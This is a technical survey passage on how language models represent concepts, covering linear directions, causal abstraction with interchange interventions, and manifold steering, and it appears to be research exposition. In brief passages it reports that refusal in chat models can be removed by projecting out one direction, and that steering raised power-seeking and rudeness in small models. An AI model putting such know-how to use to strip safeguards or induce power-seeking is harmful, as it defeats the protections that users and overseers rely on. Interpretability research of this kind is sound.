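Defining concepts by word pairs excludes many of the concepts that matter most for safety. Nguyen and Leng point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) that no pair of tokens differs only in truthfulness, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. Later work loosens the definition. Park, Choe and colleagues extend it in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) to concepts without a natural opposite,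 such as "is an animal". Xiong gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, so that "bird" becomes the region where activations exceed the thresholds for feathers, egg-laying and other attributes. Neither extension covers honesty, because honesty is not a property of the next word.

### Which representations count as the same

The toy example needed two vectors for one concept, one for reading and one for steering. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and it is easy to treat them as interchangeable. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this habit hides a deeper ambiguity. Before claiming that a concept "is" a direction, one has to decide which changes to the activations would merely redescribe the same representation. Different decisions give different hypotheses, so there is a family of linear representation hypotheses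 and not just one. (A group, in mathematics, is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and its action specifies what each of them does to the objects in question.)

Suppose someone redescribes every activation h as Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed shift. A steering vector is a displacement, the difference between two activations, so the shift cancels and

v becomes Av

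A probe has to give the same score to the redescribed activation as it gave to the original. Leaving out the shift, which a probe can absorb into its threshold, this requires

w becomes A⁻ᵀw

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The scores then agree because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

Take A = diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and start with a probe and a steering vector that are identical, v = w = (1, 1). Adding v raises the probe's score by w·v = 2, and the cosine between the two vectors is 1. After the change of coordinates,

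Av = (2, 1/2) and A⁻ᵀw = (1/2, 2)

The score still rises by 2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2 = 2. But each vector now has a squared length of 4.25, so the cosine between them is 2/4.25, or about 0.47. The two vectors were identical before and are now about 62 degrees apart, although each still has the same effect.

Yao and colleagues sort the common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive. For some familiar ones the result is:

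| Quantity | Rotation or shift | Uniform scaling | Unequal stretch, such as diag(2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a probe's score when v is added | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Exact rank (number of dimensions that the activations vary in) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Effective rank (which weighs dimensions by their relative variance) | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
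| Cosine between two steering vectors | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Norm of a steering vector | unchanged | changes | changes |

The effect of changing coordinates also depends on the method used to find the direction. Difference in means doesn't use lengths or angles, so stretching the coordinates unequally before or after computing it gives the same result. Principal component analysis, which Zou and colleagues used for their reading vectors, ranks directions by variance, and an unequal stretch can change that ranking.

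Park and colleagues had already noticed that an ordinary inner product is arbitrary here. Transforming all the word vectors by A and the final activations by A⁻ᵀ leaves every output probability the same, so training gives no basis for choosing between the two versions' angles. Their causal inner product avoids this problem by using the covariance of the word vectors, which changes with the coordinates so that the result stays the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a related theorem from 2024, which shows that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

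How much this matters varies across the model. An attention module compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others, using only their dot products. In the standard design, multiplying all queries by any invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged. The cosines between keys can therefore differ between sets of weights that produce the same output. Common position encodings restrict which matrices work but still allow unequal scaling. Yao and colleagues note that this freedom does not affect the residual stream, where most steering takes place. Stretching the stream more in some directions than in others would also usually change a real model's output, because the rescaling step between layers depends on an activation's length.

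For an engineer working with a single trained model, the angles between its vectors are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that such facts are specific to that training run until someone shows they are stable across others. Even within one model, a cosine of 0.47 between a probe and a steering vector is poor evidence that they represent different concepts, since the example produced that figure from a single concept. A cosine near 1 also doesn't show that either vector can be used in place of the other, and experiments in real models have found sizeable gaps between the two.

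The confusion also affects published claims about a single direction. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues, which found that one difference-in-means vector governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at its full length, which affects the result, and separately projected it out, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions worked, but evidence that refusal is this displacement doesn't automatically support the claim that refusal is movement along this line, or vice versa.

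### Semantic operations as displacements

If concepts are displacements, changing the meaning of a sentence in one particular way should move its activation by about the same amount in about the same direction each time. *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, May 2026) tested this with a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "The company hired three new engineers last month" entails "The company hired new engineers."

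Aljaafari and colleagues then changed the hypothesis with one of six operations. Negation gives "did not hire", antonymy "fired", and quantification "no new engineers", all of which should lead to contradiction. Specification gives "new software engineers", co-hyponymy "new designers" and abstraction "new staff", and the data set labels these neutral. (The last label is doubtful, since a company that hired engineers did hire staff.) With 300 pairs for each operation, they recorded how far the change moved the final token's activation in four models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their working assumption was

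h(changed) − h(original) = δ + ε

where δ is the same for every use of an operation and ε is noise that averages out to zero.

The displacements did carry information about the operations. A linear classifier identified which of the six operations had produced a displacement with 85 to 99 per cent accuracy, where chance is 17 per cent. Part of this accuracy came from the labels, because an operation that always yields a contradiction is easy to distinguish from one that yields a neutral label. When Aljaafari and colleagues compared only operations with the same label, accuracy was 54 per cent for the contradictions and 66 per cent for the neutral cases, where chance is 33 per cent.

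They then steered the model in the forward direction by adding an operation's average displacement to original inputs, and counted how often the model's answer changed to the operation's label. They steered in the inverse direction by subtracting the same vector from changed inputs, and counted how often the answer returned to entailment.

A pure displacement account predicts that these should work about equally well. If negation always adds δ, then adding δ to the original produces the negated sentence's activation, and subtracting δ from the negated sentence's activation restores the original. With noise, the forward result misses its target by ε and the inverse result misses by the same ε in the opposite direction, so neither has an advantage. The percentages were nothing like equal:

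| Operation | Phi-3, forward / inverse | Qwen2.5-3B, forward / inverse | Qwen3-1.7B, forward / inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 96 / 28 | 6 / 98 | 56 / 30 |
| Antonymy | 78 / 50 | 100 / 92 | 20 / 48 |
| Quantification | 26 / 6 | 22 / 0 | 42 / 28 |
| Specification | 46 / 84 | 96 / 68 | 4 / 64 |
| Co-hyponymy | 16 / 100 | 98 / 54 | 14 / 50 |
| Abstraction | 58 / 100 | 20 / 92 | 6 / 22 |

Negation was easy to add but hard to remove in Phi-3. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was almost impossible to add but could nearly always be removed. Aljaafari and colleagues also tried using the main direction of variation among an operation's displacements instead of their average. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average did better in four of the six comparisons that added an operation and tied in one, while the direction of variation did better in all six that removed one. If an operation were a single displacement, the same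 vector would work best for both.

The asymmetry doesn't settle whether the displacement is constant, because the prediction holds only if δ is added at its own length. Aljaafari and colleagues rescaled each vector to a length of 5, 10 or 20 and kept whichever worked best. Adding a vector of the wrong length can move an activation across one boundary but not back across another, even if the displacement is constant. Some of the pattern in Phi-3 does seem to depend on the labels, since the model was easily moved out of "neutral" whichever operation had put it there.

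Length might also explain the result for the fourth model, Gemma3-4B. Its operations had the most distinct subspaces of all, yet steering changed almost none of its answers. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a sign that clear geometry and ease of control are separate properties. But by their figures, the part of a typical displacement that lay in its operation's subspace was at least 43 units long at one late layer, so a push of 20 may have been too weak. The safest reading is that an average displacement captures some of what an operation does to an activation, and that a vector's success in one direction does not predict its success in the other.

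### How often anyone tests it

Experiments like this are less common than the hypothesis's popularity would suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. In a selection of papers, it finds 20 that examine the hypothesis empirically: eleven with supporting examples, six with counterexamples, two with statistical tests, and one on when it holds. It finds 38 that rely on the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors, and a few papers appear in both groups. Relying on the hypothesis doesn't make a paper's results wrong, because a steering vector can change behaviour whether or not the hypothesis is true. But a theorem about "king" and "queen" in the last layer gives little support to a paper about honesty in a middle layer.

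The survey proposes testing the hypothesis in specific settings instead of asking whether it is true in general. Researchers would specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of texts, and decide in advance how much error to allow. The feature is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map can recover it from the activations within that error.

Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of board-game moves, shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes trained on the same activations to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's were 99 per cent accurate. Black and white swap roles with every move, so "black" has no fixed direction in a model that represents pieces as "mine" or "yours". The first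 probes tested for the concept a human spectator would use, which differed from the one the model's computation was organised around.

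## The view that meaning is the part a state plays in the computation

The probe for black pieces did badly on Othello-GPT because its designers started from their own concept and searched the activations for it. Researchers can also start from a guess about how the model computes its answer. On this view, an internal state means "the sum of the first two numbers" if later layers use it as that sum, so that swapping in a different sum changes the final answer just as it would in ordinary addition. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a foundation for finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify what a network does. Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they flipped one bit of a model's written-out state.

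### Swapping one sum for another

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the test with a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. A person might first work out S = x + y and then add z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, and that the activation at a particular location holds S.

The *base* input here is (1, 2, 3), and the *source* input is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm outputs 6 on the base. On the source, S is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base but set S to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. An *interchange intervention* makes the same change in the network. We run the network on the source and record the activation at the chosen location. Then we run it on the base, replace the activation at that location with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish. If the hypothesis is correct, the network will output 12.

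If later layers ignored the location, the output would instead stay at 6. If the location held the whole total, the output would be 15, and if it held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Holding only y would also give 9, so one pair of inputs can't distinguish these two cases. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and the hypothesis requires the network to match the algorithm on all of them. It also requires a second location that behaves like z.

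Harding's use criterion requires a similar intervention, but it predicts only that performance will fall, while here the algorithm predicts the exact output. The activation that holds S may correlate with z, so a probe could read z from it. But if swapping that activation never transfers z, then z is not part of the activation's meaning.

The formal definition gives each variable of the algorithm its own block of the network's variables and a rule that maps the block's values to the variable's values. Each value of the variable then corresponds to the set of all block values that map to it, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out. So "S = 9" is the meaning of a whole set of activations. The activations for (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) can differ, as long as later layers treat them alike.

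### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

The blocks in the addition example were groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how that choice can hide a variable. Its toy network receives two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false. The network rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. This computes "p and q" correctly for all four input combinations.

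Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying p from the source into the base should change the output to "true". The neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output is still "false". But if we undo the rotation before swapping, the two points are (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the output is "true", so the network does have a variable for p, spread over both neurons.

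In general, let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and the source, R a rotation, and P the matrix that keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. The patched activation is

h* = R⁻¹ [(I − P) R h_b + P R h_s]

If the variable takes up only one direction, with unit vector v, this reduces to

h* = h_b + ((h_s − h_b)·v) v

which is steering by addition, except that the strength depends on the two inputs.

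Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained model in advance, so Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search* finds one by gradient descent. The researcher specifies a candidate algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives the answer that the swap should produce. The search performs the swap with its current rotation, then adjusts the rotation to increase the probability the network assigns to that answer. The network's weights stay fixed.

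The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

IIA = (pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm agree) / (all pairs tested)

On a task with two equally common answers, guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the method practical for larger models by also learning how many dimensions a variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

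Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Another copies the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. Both algorithms give the right answer on every input, so the network's ordinary outputs can't show which describes it better. In the first layer, the search reached an IIA of 100 per cent for the algorithm that checks both pairs and about 50 per cent for the one that copies the first object. The best alignment that used only groups of neurons scored 73 per cent for the algorithm that checks both pairs.

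They also got a perfect score on BERT, which they had fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The variable was whether the first word entails the second. But when they searched inside the part of the activation that had passed as "entailment", they could split it into a representation of one word and a representation of the other, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. If a swap carries both words across, it carries their relation across too. So the perfect score was compatible with a state that meant "entails" and with a state that meant "taxi, car", and it took a further experiment to tell them apart. (In the network that compared pairs, the same kind of search inside the "first pair matches" state found no trace of the first object.)

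Language models can fit an algorithm less neatly than the addition example does. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) looked for intermediate sums in GPT-2 small as it added three numbers from 1 to 10. Algorithms that first compute x + y, y + z or x + z all reached only moderate accuracy, and the changes from layer 5 to layer 11 were gradual. An algorithm with one intermediate sum seems to describe part of what the model does, or what it does some of the time.

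### Any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the idea of causal abstraction requires R to be a rotation. We could use any reversible map φ, swap some of the coordinates of φ(h), and then apply φ⁻¹. That sounds like a sensible generalisation, since a model might well store a variable in some curved way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it makes the test worthless. With no restriction on φ, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

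- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable assumptions for real networks.

The addition network shows roughly how the proof works. No two inputs share an activation, so we can let φ give each natural activation a code made up of the value of S and a label for the input. After the swap in our example, the code is "S = 9, input (1, 2, 3)". No natural activation has this code, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it, and we pick an unused activation from which the network outputs 12. Suitable activations exist by the third condition. We do the same for every other such code. If the base and the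 source have the same S, the swap doesn't change the base's code, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task.

The construction works even if the network has memorised all 1,000 sums. It also works for an algorithm that first computes x − z and then adds y + 2z. The map φ is now a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers.

Sutter and colleagues trained φ as a reversible neural network to test whether such a map can be found in practice, since the proof shows only that one exists. On the task of comparing pairs, rotations had worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, but this difference vanished with the more powerful neural network maps. The difference had looked like evidence about where the network held its variables. Some of the neural network maps also reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

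They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. The powerful maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect even on randomly initialised models, which don't meet the condition that the network solves the task.

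A random Pythia model doesn't compute who should get the mango. The map can recover the order of the names from the model's activations only because different texts produce different activations. If a model that has learned nothing can get the same perfect score, the score can't be evidence of what a trained model's states mean. And if every algorithm fits, finding that one fits doesn't rule out the others.

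The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that, on a naive account of what counts as carrying out a computation, nearly any physical system carries out nearly any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, because the trivial result follows even with this causal requirement in place.

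Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we assume that the model stores its variables linearly and may miss those it stores in other ways. But if we allow all maps, we will find any variable we look for.

### Keeping the map simple

Most researchers who use the method stay with linear maps. There is a decent reason for this. Later layers take their inputs through weighted sums, so a variable that a linear map can isolate is one that those layers can easily read. Geiger, Harding and Icard also report that, as of their paper, nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. (Small recurrent networks do provide examples. Some of them store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length.)

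But linear maps can produce false matches too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can combine two unrelated directions into something that looks like a variable. Suppose that a network adds two-digit numbers and that its activation has two coordinates (a, b). The first is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for all ordinary sums, and later layers add 10 × b to the answer. Then 27 + 64 = 91 has the activation (1, 0) and 18 + 11 = 29 has (−1, 0).

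Now use the reversible linear map

(a, b) → (a + 2b, a)

and call the first new coordinate "carry". The two sums become (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Swapping the second sum's "carry" into the first gives (−1, 1). To convert back, we need a = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so b is −1 and the network answers 81. This is what the school method gives for 27 + 64 if somebody forgets to carry the one. The reverse swap turns 29 into 39, which is also correct. The IIA is 100 per cent, and the network never uses a.

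Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern when Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers. Rotations alone could not align the model with the carrying algorithm, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. When the researchers moved activations within that plane, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without, and movement along the other changed the answer by 10. Removing the whole plane from the model's activations lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on the plane for carrying, since it should otherwise have got many more sums wrong. It isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may still have a carry variable somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form.

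With the same kind of map, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a Pythia model continued with "is" or "are", although English verbs do not agree with gender. The model does use whether the subject is singular or plural, and for that feature the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove, under stricter assumptions, that rotations can find false variables. So restricting the map makes false matches rarer, but even with a high score, researchers still need to check that the model uses the state when nobody is intervening.

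Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task with the names at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers got a nearly perfect score at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on, and the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to find. But a penalty requires deciding how much accuracy must improve to justify an extra layer of φ. Researchers argued about the same question for probes for years and, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues note, never settled it.

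Without settling the trade-off, we can compare how well maps of a given complexity do on the trained model and on a random copy. If the scores are equal, they reflect the map, but if the score on the trained model is far higher, training must have put something there that the map found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran a check of this kind in 2023 and found that even rotations could raise the score on a random network once its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input. The comparison wouldn't expose the false carry, because training produced both of its directions.

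### Asking for predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They agree that, in a minimal sense, the network does implement all those algorithms, because each alignment gives a way of controlling it. For example, if we force S to be 9, the network answers as if S were 9. But they argue that not every true statement of this kind explains something. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, rather than just how it handles one fixed list of inputs.

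One example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers to these two questions agree. If the child has a state that means "the second pair matches", that state should also work for pairs of up and down arrows. If it doesn't, the state meant something narrower. A lookup table for shapes and faces would fail this test because it has no entry for arrows. An algorithm carries over to new inputs only if it corresponds to parts that the system uses to process those inputs.

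The evidence for this is fairly good. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. Their maps had passed ordinary tests on held-out texts, so a stricter test needs inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal states to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. One of their methods checks whether the algorithm's key variables are present on the new input, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. Both did better on unfamiliar inputs than methods that used features chosen without regard to their causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one unfamiliar version of a task, which asked whether a price lay between two others but gave the amounts in Turkish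 lira. Huang and colleagues located their variables with linear maps, so their results are not evidence for non-linear maps.

An alignment that holds on every input in a set may fail on an input outside it. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a causal abstraction that is valid on a set of inputs but attributes the output to the wrong variable, and so mispredicts what happens on an input outside the set. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further safeguards, such as changing several variables at once and penalising maps that assume away a causal influence, but concludes that they reduce the problem without eliminating it.

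Testing more two-digit sums wouldn't expose the false carry, since the trick works on any sum where the first coordinate is right and the second has its usual effect. Sums where the first coordinate is wrong would help. On those, a model that used this coordinate for carrying should get the answer wrong by 10, and a model that contained it without using it should not. Cases where a state is mistaken show whether the model relies on it, and this is a practical reason to keep Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which Yetman wanted to drop.

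### What it adds to a behavioural test, and what it borrows

An engineer tests a steering vector by checking whether it produces the desired outputs on held-out prompts. An interchange intervention also tests outputs, but the algorithm determines in advance what each output should be, including the many cases where nothing should change. The hypothesis about S is short, yet it yields a million separate predictions. Interchange interventions can also distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs on every ordinary input, as they did for the network that compared pairs, which testing without patching cannot do.

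This account doesn't itself determine which maps to allow, and so far researchers have mostly taken that restriction from the direction account. When they use rotations, they assume that each variable has its own linear subspace. If that assumption is wrong for some variable, a low score doesn't show that the variable is missing. They take only part of the direction account, though, because the subspace can have hundreds of dimensions and no single displacement has to work for every text. In the BERT experiment, the entailment variable took up as many as 256 of 768 dimensions, and finding a subspace like that is not the same as finding a steering vector.

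A perfect score also does not justify steering at any strength. The test uses only values that the network produces on some other input, so it covers S = 9 and S = 14 but not a steering vector thirty times longer than any difference between natural activations. Combining parts of two natural activations can also create an activation that no text would produce, and whether it keeps its meaning is a separate question.

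For the concepts that matter most in AI safety, writing down the algorithm is the harder problem. With addition, everyone agrees what the answer should be when S changes from 3 to 9. For the bank's assistant, we would need a procedure that takes a question about a loan, has "candour" as one of its variables, and gives a definite answer for each value of that variable. Without that procedure, we can't compare the network's patched output with the algorithm's, and we are back to judging the vector by whether its effects look right.

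## The view that meaning lies in the shape of the whole space

It may be possible to say what an activation means by describing where it lies among other activations, even for a concept like "candour", which nobody has made a variable in a written algorithm. On this view, an activation would mean nothing by itself. It means "Wednesday" because it lies between the activations for Tuesday and Thursday and far from the one for Saturday.

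The activations a model naturally produces for a family of related concepts often lie near a curve or curved surface, which researchers call the *activation manifold*. On this view, a transformation preserves meaning if it keeps activations on the manifold and preserves their distances and order along it. For example, "three days later" should move every day three places round the week, so that Monday and Tuesday become Thursday and Friday, which are also neighbours.

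### Conceptual spaces and structural similarity

The idea comes from cognitive science, where Roger Shepard, Peter Gärdenfors and others described the concepts in a domain as points in a *conceptual space*, in which distance represents dissimilarity and guides what people infer about one thing from another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They point out that people who get the day of the week wrong most often name a neighbouring day, as one would expect if people mentally represented the days as a loop.

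In a related philosophical theory, a representation gets its content from its *structural similarity* to what it represents. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, illustrate this with a program that reads typewritten pages. The program sorts images of characters into types that match the letters of the alphabet, so images grouped by shape are also grouped by letter. The match can be partial. Mamak and Miłkowski also require a mechanism that uses the match and can detect when two sources of information disagree. They therefore hold that representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that compares tables of similarities between items, can't fully characterise such a mechanism by itself. As with Harding's use criterion, a circle of weekdays in a model's activations isn't enough for representation unless later layers use it as a circle.

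### Seven days on a circle

In a hypothetical example, the seven days lie at equal steps round a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's position. When the activation is at Monday's position, Monday scores 1, and Sunday and Tuesday each score 0.62.

Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), is as far from Monday as any day. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), deep inside the circle. There Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20 each, Monday and Thursday score 0.05, and the other days score below zero. If some unrelated word had a constant score of 0.3, it would now score higher than every day of the week. Halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle, the activation lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, which both score 0.90.

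The problem is starker with the twelve months, because January and July are exactly opposite. The straight line between them passes through the centre, where all twelve months score zero. January scores highest before the centre and July scores highest after it, so the model would jump from January to July without February through June ever leading.

The circle also shows why "one day later" can't be a single steering vector. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart, so adding the first vector at Thursday would move the activation nearly opposite to the step toward Friday. Rotating the plane by a seventh of a turn works for every day. This rotation isn't the addition of a fixed vector, but it is still an affine map, with a rotation as its matrix W.

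### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B with four simple tasks. There were 49 prompts about weekdays (such as what day comes four days after Monday), 84 about what month comes some months after another, 48 about what letter comes one or two places after a given letter, and 909 about how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of the model's 32.

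To fit the activation manifold, they reduced the activations to the 64 dimensions with the most variance, then averaged the activations for all prompts with the same correct answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through given points, to these averages. The spline is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

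They fitted a second curve, the *behaviour manifold*, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for all other words. The distance between two lists p and q was the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no answer in common. If the model were always certain, any two different days would be at distance 1, and the order of the week would not show. It does show, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days.

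Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the behaviour curve, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. The correlations were weaker for straight-line distances between activations, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, and weaker than the interventions. The researchers joined the letters and the ages in their known order, so the length of a path from age 20 to age 50 is the sum of thirty steps. If the steps along each curve are roughly equal in length, the distances along both curves are roughly proportional to the difference in age, and they must correlate. Even points scattered at random in 64 dimensions would pass this test if joined in numerical order. It also isn't surprising that activations and outputs have similar shapes at layer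 28, because only a few layers remain after it.

### Steering along the curve

To steer from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path between the two averages. The straight path was

(1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

for t from 0 to 1. For the curved path, they moved evenly along the spline instead. Both paths start and end at the same averages, so they differ only in between.

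On the curved path, the model's answer went from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of that path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. This is roughly what the toy circle predicts.

The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour curve by adding up the distance to its nearest point at all 50 steps. Straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far as curved paths on average. However, the comparison was uneven, because the researchers replaced the whole activation on the straight path but only the part in the 64 dimensions on the curved path, keeping the rest from the prompt.

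In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and replaced only the 64-dimensional part on both paths, and the difference nearly disappeared. In the table, lower scores mean more natural outputs, and only the two numbers within a cell can be compared.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues, curved / straight | Oozeer and colleagues, curved / straight |
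|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.101 / 0.101 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.115 / 0.112 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.023 / 0.026 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.208 / 0.188 |

This doesn't show that the curve is useless, because neither path steered well in the second experiment. On the weekday task, the model's most likely next word was a weekday at only 4 or 5 per cent of the points. On the age task, the curved path took the model through 95 per cent of the ages in between. So the curve seems to put the intermediate answers in the right order, but it is unclear how much of the advantage in naturalness comes from the curve and how much from leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

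Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce those outputs, starting from a straight line. The optimiser had no access to the activation curve, yet it bent the line towards that curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting paths scored 0.77 for weekdays (against 0.42 for a straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24). These scores don't show a complete match, because they ignore any departure in directions that the activation curve doesn't use. But they are good evidence that the bend matters for the later layers' computation.

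The clearest support for the view that meaning is position comes from a task that gives words new meanings within the prompt. The researchers assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted column and left the row almost unchanged, and the other coordinate did the reverse. Nothing in the model's training connects "film" with a square on a grid, so the word's position must come from the words around it in the walk.

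Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that manifolds could also help with the non-linear representation dilemma, which is that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. A curve fitted to natural activations is much more constrained than such a map because nobody adjusts it to make the interventions succeed, but it still depends on the labels and order that the researcher supplies.

### Personas and other looser concepts

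Most concepts that people want to steer have no natural order, unlike the dates in a calendar. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that doesn't need one. It maps each activation to new coordinates built from products of the old ones, moves it in a straight line there, in the direction from one class average to the other, and maps the result back. In the original coordinates, this step is usually curved, and its size and direction depend on where the activation started.

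They compared this curved method with the straight method of adding a difference in means, using two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, the curved method produced the larger shift in seven of eight cases. It raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight method. In open-ended writing, the straight method did better in four of eight cases and tied in one. It raised Llama's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, while the curved method raised it by 26.1.

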